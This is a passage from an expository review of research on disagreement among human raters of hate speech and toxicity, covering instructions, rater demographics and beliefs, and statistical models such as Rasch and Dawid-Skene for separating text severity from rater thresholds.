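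Raters' answers can differ and still be compatible when a comment has more than one implication and each rater picks a different one. One comment about an earthquake in Turkey discusses whether God was punishing the country and accuses President Erdoğan of abandoning secularism. One rater recorded that harm had come to Muslim Turks, and two others recorded that Erdoğan or his government had behaved badly. The comment supports all of these answers, but an agreement coefficient would count them as disagreement.

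Errors were most common on the question of whether the implication was negative, where few answers could be compatible. On the question about time, nearly all the disagreements were compatible answers or differences of interpretation. Schouten and colleagues report agreement of at least 72% on single questions, but for the implication as a whole, identical answers, corrected errors and compatible answers add up to only 43%. Anyone training a model to reproduce whole implications should therefore expect more than one acceptable answer for most comments.

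The review also gives a workable test for errors. An answer was a mistake by the rater's own standard if the rater withdraws it after rereading the text and hearing the other interpretation. If the rater understands the objection and keeps the answer, the disagreement has some other cause.

### Adding a definition

Experiments with randomly assigned instructions show how much the wording of a task affects the labels. For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues collected German tweets from the 2016 refugee debate and showed 20 of them to 56 people. Twenty-five participants saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition.

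| | With the definition | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Called hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Wanted banned | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Average offensiveness, 1 to 6 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

The definition did not consistently improve agreement, which was very low in both groups. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the three questions. The difference between the groups in the share of tweets called hate speech could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

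The definition also did little to change which tweets people considered hateful. The share of participants who called each tweet hate speech correlated at 0.895 between the two groups. With alphas this low, averages over 25 and 31 people are noisy enough that we would expect a correlation of only about 0.86 to 0.92 even if both groups had received identical instructions. The observed correlation falls within that range, so the groups behaved like two samples from one pool, in Wong and colleagues' terms.

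Giving participants a definition had the clearest effect on whether they would ban a tweet (p = 0.01). Participants without the definition called many tweets hateful that they would not have banned. Those with it gave different answers to the two questions in only 18 of 500 cases. Since the definition came from Twitter's rules, they may have reasoned that anything it covers is already against the rules. If so, they were reporting what the policy required, while the other group was giving an opinion in answer to the same question about banning.

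### Detailed instructions

A later experiment suggests that Ross and colleagues' definition was too short. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset. One group received the descriptive question, another received the prescriptive question with detailed guidelines, and the third received the same prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech.

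| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The third group made it possible to separate the effect of the question's wording from that of the guidelines. Asking about criteria instead of feelings made almost no difference, and the raters given the short definition disagreed about mostly the same tweets as those giving their opinions. The raters with the definition probably relied on their own views when it didn't settle a case. The prevalence paradox can't explain the difference in kappa because, judging by the figures, the less common label made up between 17% and 21% of ratings in every group.

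Detailed guidelines also seem to make raters more consistent with themselves. By the formula for two raters, people contradict themselves, on average, no more often than they disagree with each other. The raters with detailed guidelines disagreed on 6.3% of tweets, so they should repeat their answers at least 93.7% of the time, compared with 74.5% for Abercrombie and colleagues' raters. The two groups were different people labeling different texts, and nobody retested the raters with guidelines. Still, the gap suggests that much of the inconsistency in hate speech labeling comes from having no rule for unclear cases rather than from carelessness.

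A builder who relabels a dataset with much more detailed guidelines should therefore expect many labels to change. Most of the changes would result from the new guidelines, and only some would correct labels that were wrong under the original ones.

### Adding the conversation

Raters often see a comment without the discussion around it. *Toxicity Detection* (2020) compared the labels two groups gave to 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the discussion title and the comment it answered. In preliminary trials with more of the conversation, raters had tended to ignore the context completely, so the researchers also asked whether the previous comment was less, more or equally toxic, which a rater can't answer without reading it. A dataset builder who only displays the context can't be sure it influenced the labels.

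Comparing labels from a group that saw context with labels from a group that didn't overstates the effect of context on individual labels, because different people would disagree even if they saw the same thing. Adding a second group without context would show how many labels change just because the annotators are different. The dialect experiment with African American English has a similar problem for single tweets, but not for its comparison of average ratings.

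Context probably matters a great deal for a few comments and little for the rest. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) compares Perspective's scores with labels from raters who had seen the previous comment. It concludes that showing a classifier the previous comment may visibly help only on posts whose toxicity depends enough on that comment. This evidence is indirect, since Perspective was trained on comments labeled without context and might make poor use of it.

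A rater who sees only a single comment makes no mistake in labelling it toxic if it seems toxic alone, even if it is harmless as a reply to a friend's joke. The label is correct for a classifier that will also see only single comments, but wrong for a moderator who has the whole thread.

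## How ratings vary with who the rater is

Two people can rate the same comment in the same thread differently under the same guidelines because of their experiences or beliefs. To study this, researchers ask raters about themselves and compare the answers with their ratings. They often find differences between groups, but most are small compared with the differences within groups. Researchers disagree about how dataset builders should respond.

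### A survey of 17,280 people

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar and colleagues recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan in batches of 20. The researchers deliberately included many comments like those that had divided raters in a pilot.

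The study counted a comment as flagged when a rater called it at least "moderately toxic", and estimated how the odds of a flag changed with each trait, with the other traits held constant. The last column of the table converts the odds into a probability, assuming the comparison rater flags 25% of comments.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 38% |
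| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 35% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 33% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 31% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 29% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 27% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 25% |
| Woman | Man | 0.95 (not significant) | 24% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 21% |

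Religion has the strongest association with toxicity ratings, though part of it may come from survey habits. Someone who tends to pick the top answer on any scale will say that religion is very important and will also flag more comments. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have been targets of abuse feel for other victims, while people who often see abuse get used to it. But participants answered the questions about being targeted and seeing abuse after rating the comments, which may have changed what they remembered or counted as toxic.

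The model also gives only one figure per trait, averaged across comments. If conservatives flag some comments more often than liberals do and others less often, the differences cancel out and politics seems not to matter.

### Beliefs, identity and the subject of the text

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found differences of this kind. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five contained swear words, and five were in African American English. Participants then filled in questionnaires about their attitudes, including one on racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. The table shows how participants' attitudes correlated with their average ratings.

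| Attitude | Anti-Black posts: offensive | Anti-Black posts: racist | Posts with swear words: offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | Not significant |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | Not significant |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 | 0.25 |

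Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, but they found the posts with swearing more offensive. A survey that mixes both kinds of post could easily show no difference between the two groups.

Participants' race predicted their ratings much less well than their racist beliefs did. Black participants gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5 and white participants 3.59, a standardized difference of 0.30. Since only 13% of participants were Black, this amounts to a correlation of about 0.10. Race therefore accounts for about 1% of the variance in participants' average ratings, and racist beliefs for 26%. The figure for beliefs is inflated, though, because one of the posts plays down anti-Black racism, and people who agree with it will score high on racist beliefs almost by definition.

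In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post, as in an ordinary dataset. Raters with racist beliefs still tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings, but these ratings were no longer clearly associated with the rater's race, gender or politics.

Black and white participants in the first study did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. The standardized difference was 0.14, but the study had only about 83 Black participants, so the 95% interval is wide, from roughly −0.09 to 0.37. It is therefore unclear from this study whether hiring more Black raters would reduce the tendency to mark this dialect as toxic.

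The effect of raters' politics also varies in newer data. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), raters further to the right were more likely to label posts about US elections as hate speech, the reverse of the pattern for anti-Black posts. The correlation was only about 0.14, and Cramér's V, which measures association between categories from 0 to 1, was 0.17.

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (*Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, 2022) tested whether raters react more strongly to attacks on their own group. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which about 10,000 people answered ten questions about each comment and marked the groups it targeted. Their statistical model accounted for how hateful each comment was and how readily each rater gave high ratings. The analysis covered 4,276 Black or white raters who had judged comments about both groups.

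For the median Black rater, the odds of choosing the next higher answer were 1.42 times as high for comments targeting Black people as for comments targeting white people. For the median white rater, they were 0.97 times as high. If the median Black rater has an even chance of choosing the higher answer for a comment about white people, the chance is 59% for an equally hateful comment about Black people.

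Individual raters varied far more than these medians suggest. Both groups included people who leaned each way, and most raters' leanings were too small to distinguish from chance, partly because each had judged only about six such comments. Among eight racial groups, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters gave significantly higher ratings to comments about their own group, but Latinx raters did not, although there were many of them. The own-group effect may be somewhat exaggerated because raters decided whom a comment targeted, and people may be more likely to notice that a comment is about their group when it strikes them as hateful.

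### Over 100 ratings of each conversation

Most datasets have too few ratings of each text to compare how different groups rated it. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, therefore had every rater judge all 350 conversations. They recruited people in the United States and aimed for equal numbers in twelve combinations of race and age group. They excluded 19 of the 123 raters for careless work, leaving 104. A second set, of 990 conversations, has raters in India and the United States but only 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

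Raters answered 16 safety questions about each of the 350 conversations, and a single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". Someone who answers "yes" by mistake 1% of the time would therefore call 15% of safe conversations unsafe (1 − 0.99¹⁶). So small differences in how readily people answer "yes" can produce large differences in the overall label. Even so, the raters were more lenient than safety experts. Their majority label differed from the expert's on 34% of the conversations, and in most of those cases only the expert chose "unsafe".

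*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation that Black and White raters judged differently. A user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White raters.

With so few raters, the 95% interval for this gap of 34 percentage points runs from about 7 to 60 points. A gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, so about seven of 350 conversations would show one even if Black and White raters did not differ as groups. The history of lynching makes this particular gap easy to believe, but a builder who searched the dataset for the largest gaps would find a mix of real differences and chance ones.

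Homan and colleagues also analyzed all 1,340 conversations and 252 raters with a multilevel model that has an intercept for each rater and each conversation. The intercepts alone explained 59% of the variance. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this only to 60%. A rater's intercept already includes whatever that person's background contributes, so the one-point increase doesn't measure how much of the variance demographics explain.

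Without the intercepts, the demographic traits and the collection phase together explained 28% of the variation. The phase made the largest difference, and the last phase had new raters and, by design, more unsafe conversations, so neither figure isolates the effect of demographics.

Race and gender had no clear effect separately but did in combination. East Asian women had about half the odds of White men of calling a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women had higher odds than White raters. Combining characteristics soon leaves few raters in each group. Homan and colleagues report that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as comparable White raters to call a conversation unsafe. But there were only ten Indigenous raters, and the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are compatible with no difference. Their findings on age are unusable because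 they report its effect in opposite directions in different places.

### What a small gap can do

Suppose a stricter group rates a text 0.2 points higher on average than another group, on a scale from 0 to 4, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1.2. The standardized difference is 0.2 ÷ 1.2 = 0.17. If the ratings in each group follow a bell curve, the two distributions overlap by 93%. A random member of the stricter group rates the text higher than a random member of the other group 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. If the groups are equally large, group membership accounts for 0.7% of the variance in ratings.

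A gap of 0.2 points between two groups' average ratings can move many texts across a cutoff. Suppose a dataset builder has 10,000 texts, collects enough ratings to make the averages precise, and flags every text with an average of 2 or more. In the more lenient group's ratings, 800 texts reach 2 and another 400 fall between 1.8 and 2. If the stricter group rates every text 0.2 points higher, it flags 1,200 texts, 50% more. Texts with averages far from the cutoff, such as 0.5 or 3.5, get the same label from both groups.

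Chance affects a text's average rating more when the text has only five ratings. The standard error of the average is then 1.2 ÷ √5 = 0.54, more than twice the 0.2-point gap between the groups. A text with a true average of 1.9 in one group and 2.1 in the other would be flagged 43% of the time by five raters from the first group and 57% of the time by five from the second. A researcher would need about 565 people from each group to detect the gap reliably on a single text, but the racial groups in DICES have between 13 and 25 people.

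In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters scored AI-generated images from 0 to 4 for how harmful they personally found them. Women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85, while Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also reports higher scores from women and non-White raters. But when the raters in *Whose View of Safety?* judged how harmful other people would find the images, the gender gap shrank from 0.23 to 0.09 and the gap between Black and White raters from 0.43 to 0.20. A dataset builder can therefore considerably change the measured difference between groups by changing the question.

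### Groups and individuals

Because groups can differ in this way, many researchers want dataset builders to recruit a diverse pool of raters and record who they are. Homan and colleagues recommend large pools from a broad demographic range, even if each person rates fewer texts. Sap and colleagues also want builders to report raters' attitudes. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that members of a minority should review content about that minority.

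The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether an individual's ratings can be predicted from the groups that person belongs to, using 5,002 of the raters that Kumar and colleagues had recruited.

The baseline model had a shared component that processed the comment and a separate output layer for each rater. Other versions added layers shared by raters of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. Control versions used randomly assigned groups instead.

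| Raters | Baseline F1 | With real gender groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the results for the other traits were similar. But the baseline had already learned from each person's own ratings, which may contain any information a group label would add. The experiment therefore can't show whether demographics help predict the ratings of a new rater.

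Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five datasets with 2,614 raters in all, including the 350 DICES conversations and a set of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict individual ratings from the text alone, from the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and an ID number for the rater.

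When raters in the model's training data rated new texts, their demographic traits improved its predictions a little and their identification numbers improved them much more. For new raters, the traits gave no meaningful improvement over the text alone. The gains from traits came mainly from raters with a rare combination of them, which the model could use like an identification number to recognize individuals. It learned hardly anything about how groups rate.

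These negative results are compatible with real group differences. Suppose 60% of one group and 70% of an equally large group would flag a text. Guessing that every rater will flag it is right 65% of the time, and knowing a rater's group doesn't improve the prediction because most raters in both groups would flag it. But for the lynching conversation, with equal numbers of Black and White raters, guessing by race would be right 67% of the time, compared with 53% for guessing "unsafe" for everyone. Group differences that large are probably too rare to raise a model's average performance.

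Kumar and colleagues also found more variation between individuals than between groups. They adjusted the score above which the Perspective classifier labels a comment toxic. Setting this cutoff separately for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, and setting it for each person improved accuracy by 86%. The small effect of rater traits in PluriHarms fits this pattern.

The evidence supports recruiting a diverse pool of raters, because average ratings can differ enough between groups to change labels, especially for texts about a particular group. It doesn't support treating one Black rater as a stand-in for Black users, or asking a language model to imitate a rater from a list of traits. However, Orlikowski and colleagues didn't include raters' beliefs in either of their studies, and they concede in the 2023 study that a rater's group may matter more when the text is about that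 group.

### Groups found by chance

In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tried to determine how much disagreement any grouping of raters could explain. They used a normalized measure of how far ratings are from having a single peak. For each text, they looked for any group of at least three raters whose ratings had a single peak, whether or not its members had anything in common. If no such group exists, no trait of the raters can fully account for the split.

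Some comments in the data from Kumar and colleagues and from Sap and colleagues, with five or six raters each, had no group of three or more raters whose ratings formed a single peak. For example, if the ratings are 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4, every set of three or more has at least two peaks. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest that the raters may not include the people who would explain the split. A simpler explanation is that five people are often too few for any three to agree.

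In DICES, random groupings of raters always produced a group whose ratings had a single peak. Such a group was certain to be possible, because with 123 raters and three possible answers, at least 41 raters must have given the same answer. With this many raters, anyone who tries enough groupings will find some that seem to explain a disagreement, even if the groupings are meaningless.

Researchers who test real demographic groups face a milder form of this problem. If they test 20 groups that don't differ from other raters, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Five racial groups, three age groups and two genders make 30 combinations, which raises the chance to 79%. Splitting the 104 remaining raters in DICES this way would also leave an average of fewer than four per combination.

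Holm's correction reduces the risk of false findings. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 20, the next below 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on until one fails. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos use this correction, but apparently only among the groups within one trait, such as race. The data from Kumar and colleagues have ten traits, so the chance of at least one false finding across them could still be about 40%.

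One measure of a group's part in the disagreement compares how split its members are with how split random groups of the same size are. In DICES, the significant values are all below 0.14, out of a maximum of 1. In the data from Kumar and colleagues, the value for Black raters is 0.21. Transgender raters have the highest value, 0.53, but it is based on only 31 observations. The sign of a value is hard to interpret because the formula and its explanation give it opposite meanings.

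Their significance test is also too easy to pass. As they describe it, they test whether the real group differs from the average of the random groups, when they should test whether it is more extreme than most of them. With 100 random groupings, a real group only 0.2 standard deviations from the average would count as significant, although about 84% of random groups would lie at least that far away. Their conclusion that gender and race consistently explain polarization therefore needs better evidence. Their values also don't measure what share of the total disagreement follows group lines, so variance figures like the 2% in PluriHarms remain the better guide to that share.

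### What paid online workers cannot show

Many of these ratings come from convenience samples of whoever signs up for the work. Of the people Kumar and colleagues recruited, 40% were between 25 and 34, and only 3% were 65 or older. The researchers argue that their results would hold even if some groups were over- or underrepresented, because the model estimates each trait's effect separately. This is true only if group members who do paid online tasks rate comments the same way as those who don't, and people over 65 who work on Mechanical Turk may well be unusual for their age.

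Rating harmful comments also puts some people off. Kumar and colleagues warned participants that the comments could make them feel targeted or hurt. The people most affected by abuse may have declined to take part, in which case the survey underestimates how strongly their groups react. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting more of them repeatedly exposes people to attacks on their own community. Sachdeva and colleagues would rather train majority raters to notice what minority raters notice.

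A convenience sample can show that a belief goes with certain ratings among participants, but not what share of the public finds a post hateful. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, 59% of participants were liberal and 29% conservative, so their average rating of the anti-Black posts is probably higher than a representative sample's would be. Samples from one country also can't show how people elsewhere would judge the same posts. Because researchers can't randomly assign religion or race, they can't rule out that some unmeasured difference explains a gap between groups' ratings.

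Matching a sample of raters to the population solves part of the problem. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists one dataset, POPQUORN, as representative of the United States by sex, age, race and education. POPQUORN supplied the offensiveness ratings for the 2025 experiment with Llama, so the failure to predict new raters also occurred outside convenience samples. But matching on four traits doesn't guarantee a typical mix of attitudes to racism or free speech, which were more strongly associated with ratings of anti-Black posts. To estimate how a population would judge a text, a dataset builder would need to select people from it at random and persuade most of them to take part, including those who wouldn't otherwise sign up to read abuse.

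## Separating how severe a text is from how readily its rater flags it

A text's average rating depends partly on who rated it. When raters' assignments overlap enough, a statistical model can estimate both each text's severity and each rater's threshold for flagging. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the model's assumptions match the way people rate.

### The many-facet Rasch model

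In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model of exams in which a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends on the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. John Linacre extended it in the late 1980s to exams that judges mark. For harm ratings, the text takes the pupil's place and the rater takes the judge's:

log(P(option k) ÷ P(option k − 1)) = text severity − item difficulty − rater threshold − step k.

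The left side of the equation is the log-odds that the rater chooses an option on the scale instead of the one just below it. Text severity is the text's position on the harm scale. An item is one of the questions that raters answer, such as whether a comment is insulting, and its difficulty is high if only very severe texts get a "yes". A higher rater threshold lowers the odds of a high answer from that rater on every text. The step is the extra severity needed to move up one option, for example from "agree" to "strongly agree". All four terms are in logits, and a difference of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Papers on the model usually call the rater threshold the rater's "severity", although raters with a high value flag less.

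A yes/no question has only one step, and the probability of a "yes" is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the right side of the equation. Suppose a text has a severity of 1, and the item difficulty and the step are both 0. For a rater with a threshold of −1, d is 2 and the probability of a flag is 0.88. For a rater with a threshold of 1, d is 0 and the probability is 0.50. The two will disagree about such texts half the time without either making a mistake, and the first rater will be the one who flags the text in 88% of those disagreements.

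Comparing two raters on the same texts removes the texts' severity from the calculation. Each rater's odds of flagging are e raised to the power of d, so

P(only A flags) ÷ P(only B flags) = e^(B's threshold − A's threshold).

In the example this ratio is e² = 7.4, however severe the text is. In the October 2026 audit of chatbot exchanges, person 1 alone flagged 68 exchanges and person 2 alone flagged ten. The ratio of 6.8 implies that their thresholds are about 1.9 logits apart, close to the gap of 2 in the example.

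The calculation assumes that each rater applies one threshold to all texts, but conservatives in the earlier survey of attitudes tended to be lenient about anti-Black posts and strict about swearing. The model also assumes that all raters distinguish mild from severe texts equally well, but some people answer carelessly. Analysts look for such raters with fit statistics, which measure how far a rater's answers depart from the model's predictions.

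### The Measuring Hate Speech scale

The largest application to harmful text is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has 50,070 comments and 11,143 raters. Its builders deliberately sampled comments from the whole range of hatefulness. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes the ten items that raters answered. Nine originally had five options, and the question about hate speech had three. The table gives the number of options left after the researchers merged some, and the difficulties that Kennedy and colleagues estimated.

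| Item | Options after merging | Difficulty (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 5 | −2.62 |
| Disrespect | 5 | −2.26 |
| Attacking or defending a group | 4 | −1.10 |
| Insult | 4 | −0.94 |
| Calling a group inferior | 2 | −0.51 |
| Dehumanization | 2 | 0.61 |
| Humiliation | 3 | 0.63 |
| Hate speech | 2 | 0.86 |
| Call for violence | 2 | 2.22 |
| Call for genocide | 2 | 3.11 |

The difficulties mostly follow the order the researchers expected, which is evidence that the items measure a common property. For any comment and rater, the odds of a "yes" on violence are about 2.4 times the odds of a "yes" on genocide (e^0.89).

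One comment, which swears at an immigrant and demands that they learn the language, has a score of 1.18. For a rater with a threshold of 0, the predicted log-odds of calling it dehumanizing are 1.18 − 0.61 = 0.57, or a probability of 64%. *Rating the Raters* reports that 65.2% of human raters called what appears to be the same comment dehumanizing. This example shows how to read the scale but doesn't test it independently, because the researchers estimated the scale from ratings that included this comment.

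The ratings also changed the theory behind the scale. The original scheme placed counterspeech, which opposes hate, farthest from genocidal speech, beyond supportive comments. But the example of counterspeech, which argued that Muslims in America rarely shoot anyone, scored −0.82, closer to the hateful end than a bisexual person's friendly offer to listen, which scored −2.99. The later description places supportive speech farthest from genocidal speech and has seven levels instead of eight.

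Each rater received 26 comments. Six came from a reference set chosen to illustrate the levels of the scale, and four people rated each of the other comments. This overlap makes it possible to separate a comment's severity from how readily its raters flag comments, and Kennedy and colleagues confirmed that it linked all the raters and comments into one network. If two groups of raters had seen entirely different comments, adding one logit to every threshold in the first group and to the severity of every comment it rated would have left all the predicted probabilities unchanged. It would then have been impossible to tell from the ratings whether the first group flagged comments less readily or had milder comments.

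The published scores depend on which raters passed the researchers' quality checks. The researchers excluded raters whose answers were too erratic or too uniform, whose thresholds were extreme, who worked too fast, who missed obvious target groups, or whose internet addresses were suspicious. This removed 24% of the raters and 21% of the comments, leaving 8,472 raters and 39,565 comments. Rasch analysts prefer to collect data that fit the model rather than choose a more flexible model. But good fit among the remaining raters is then weaker evidence that the model describes people in general.

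### What a reliability of 94% means

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for the comments' severity scores, so error accounts for about 6% of their variance. But raters' agreement on the individual items was low. Sachdeva and colleagues found alphas below 0.5 for most items, although merging response options raised every alpha.

Both figures can be correct because alpha concerns single answers, while a comment's score combines up to 40 of them, from four raters on ten items. By the Spearman–Brown formula, answers with a reliability of only 0.28 would produce an average with a reliability of 0.94 if their errors were independent. The model also adjusts for differences in rater thresholds, which alpha counts as disagreement. The variance between texts is also large, because the corpus includes many very hateful and very friendly comments.

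The choice of texts also affects alpha. *Rating the Raters* reports human alphas from 0.54 to 0.81 on the 70 reference comments. Raters probably agreed more on these comments because the researchers had picked clear examples.

One person's ten answers are unlikely to have independent errors. At the extreme, if a rater's ten answers share all their error, four raters would raise the reliability from 0.28 to only 0.61. The true figure presumably lies between 0.61 and 0.94. According to Winsteps' *Reliability*, a page of its manual, the software that Kennedy and colleagues used overestimates reliability if raters act as "scoring machines" rather than independent experts, much as if someone scanned the same exam sheets twice and counted them as two exams. Kennedy and colleagues plan to use a model that allows for such dependence.

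Even with a reliability of 0.94, the scores of individual comments are fairly uncertain. The scores have a standard deviation of about 2.06 logits, so a typical standard error is 2.06 × √0.06 = 0.50, and a 95% interval is about one logit either way. Dividing the true standard deviation by this error gives about four distinguishable levels of hatefulness, and a less strict formula in the manual gives between five and six. This fits the finding that some neighboring levels in the original eight-level scheme had nearly the same average score.

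Kennedy and colleagues also report a rater reliability of 0.94, which means that the model can distinguish the raters' thresholds, not that the raters agree. Winsteps' *Reliability and separation of measures* explains that a low value is better when raters are meant to be interchangeable. Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability* gives an example with a rater reliability of 0.94 and exact agreement of 29.5%, compared with 21.6% expected.

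Neither figure shows that the scores are valid, because raters can agree reliably on a biased judgment, as Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge. Their claim that adjusting for thresholds makes agreement statistics unnecessary is too strong. The adjustment removes constant differences between raters but not disagreements about particular comments, and a dataset builder still needs to know how large those disagreements are.

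### Dawid and Skene's model

Unlike the Rasch model, Dawid and Skene's model assumes that every text has one true category. They developed it to combine several answers about the same patient. It describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often that rater gives each label to texts of each true category.

Suppose 10% of texts are harmful. Two raters each flag 90% of harmful texts and 30% of harmless ones, while a third flags 80% and 2%. The first two flag a text and the third does not. The probability that a text is harmful and gets these labels is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.016, and the probability that it is harmless and gets them is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.079. The text therefore has only a 17% chance of being harmful, even though a majority flagged it.

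In practice nobody knows the confusion matrices in advance, but an algorithm can estimate them. It starts from the majority labels, estimates each rater's error rates, uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each text is harmful, and repeats the last two steps until the figures stop changing. If most raters share a misconception, the algorithm will treat it as correct and count the minority's correct answers as errors.

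Multiplying the raters' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent once the true category is known. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this model a simplification of reality that has nonetheless been very useful. Differences in severity are enough to break independence. Suppose half the harmful texts are so severe that every rater flags them, while each rater independently flags only half the mild ones. Each rater then misses 25% of harmful texts. If errors were independent across all harmful texts, two raters would both miss about 6% of them, but they actually both miss 12.5%.

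*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model for combining labels from several language models when each may have its own biases. Shared biases are more dangerous because they make agreement weaker evidence that a label is correct. Suppose 5% of texts are harmful, and three language models each flag 80% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones. If all three flag a text and their errors are independent, the probability that it is harmful is 99.5%. If the three always give the same answer, the probability is only 46%.

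The model can also need more data than harm datasets provide. With five options, each confusion matrix contains 20 free numbers, so the model would have to estimate more than 220,000 numbers for a single item across the 11,143 raters in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Each rater labeled only 26 comments. A Rasch model instead estimates one threshold per rater from up to 260 answers. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes a compromise that gives each rater a separate confusion matrix but pulls the matrices toward a common pattern.

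Ordered scales present a further problem. As *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out, the model treats the options as unrelated categories and ignores how hard each text is. Calling a mildly harmful text "harmless" then has no more connection to calling it "moderately harmful" than to calling it "extremely harmful". An extension called GLAD adds the difficulty of each text:

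P(correct label) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−rater ability × text easiness)).

For a very difficult text, GLAD's easiness parameter is near 0, and even the best rater has only a 50% chance of labeling the text correctly. Under GLAD, an even split among raters therefore implies a hard question with a hidden correct answer. This assumption suits a medical diagnosis, or a prescriptive scheme whose guidelines cover the case, but not a survey of what people find hateful.

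### Raters who form clusters

Raters may also fall into groups with different ideas of harm. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) describes several older models that group raters by their confusion matrices but still estimate one true label. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption of a single true label and estimated a separate severity scale for each group.

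They had ten people judge whether each of 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration was racist. Alpha was 0.389. The raters unanimously cleared 23.8% of the comments and unanimously flagged 5.2%, and the number of flags per rater ranged from 379 to 1,575. In their model,

P(flag) = Φ(discrimination × severity − threshold),

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. Discrimination, which the Rasch model assumes to be equal for everyone, measures how sharply a rater separates milder comments from more severe ones. Severity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

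A rater has a 50% chance of flagging a comment whose severity equals the rater's threshold divided by their discrimination. For the rater with the fewest flags, that severity is 1.4 standard deviations above the average comment (2.03 ÷ 1.47). For the rater with the most, it is just below the average. Discrimination ranges from 1.20 to 2.25. The least discriminating rater would flag a comment one standard deviation above their own 50% point 88% of the time, and the most discriminating rater would do so 99% of the time.

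The model assigned six raters to one cluster and four to another. Each cluster included raters with high and low thresholds, so the split wasn't simply between strict and lenient raters. The clusters' severity scores correlated at 0.60. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 30% of comments are above average on one cluster's scale and below average on the other's. Comments on which the clusters disagreed contained more political terms, while those that both found racist contained more offensive language and stereotypes. Averaging all ten raters' scores would hide this distinction.

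Cucco and colleagues conclude that a single scale cannot capture how the raters judged racism. Their method estimated the number of scales from the data and could have returned one, which supports the conclusion. But they compare a model that allows the scales to correlate with one that does not, and they give no figure for a model restricted to one scale. With only ten raters, a single unusual one could also affect where the division falls.

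The model places each rater in only one cluster, so it can't represent someone who shares one group's view of insults and the other's view of political commentary. It also assumes all answers are genuine. Cucco and colleagues suggest extending it to allow for raters who flag at random or miss obvious racism because they are tired. The ten raters had similar backgrounds, so the clusters show that people can split into groups without an obvious demographic difference, but not how many views exist among Italians.

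### Whether a rater's scores follow severity

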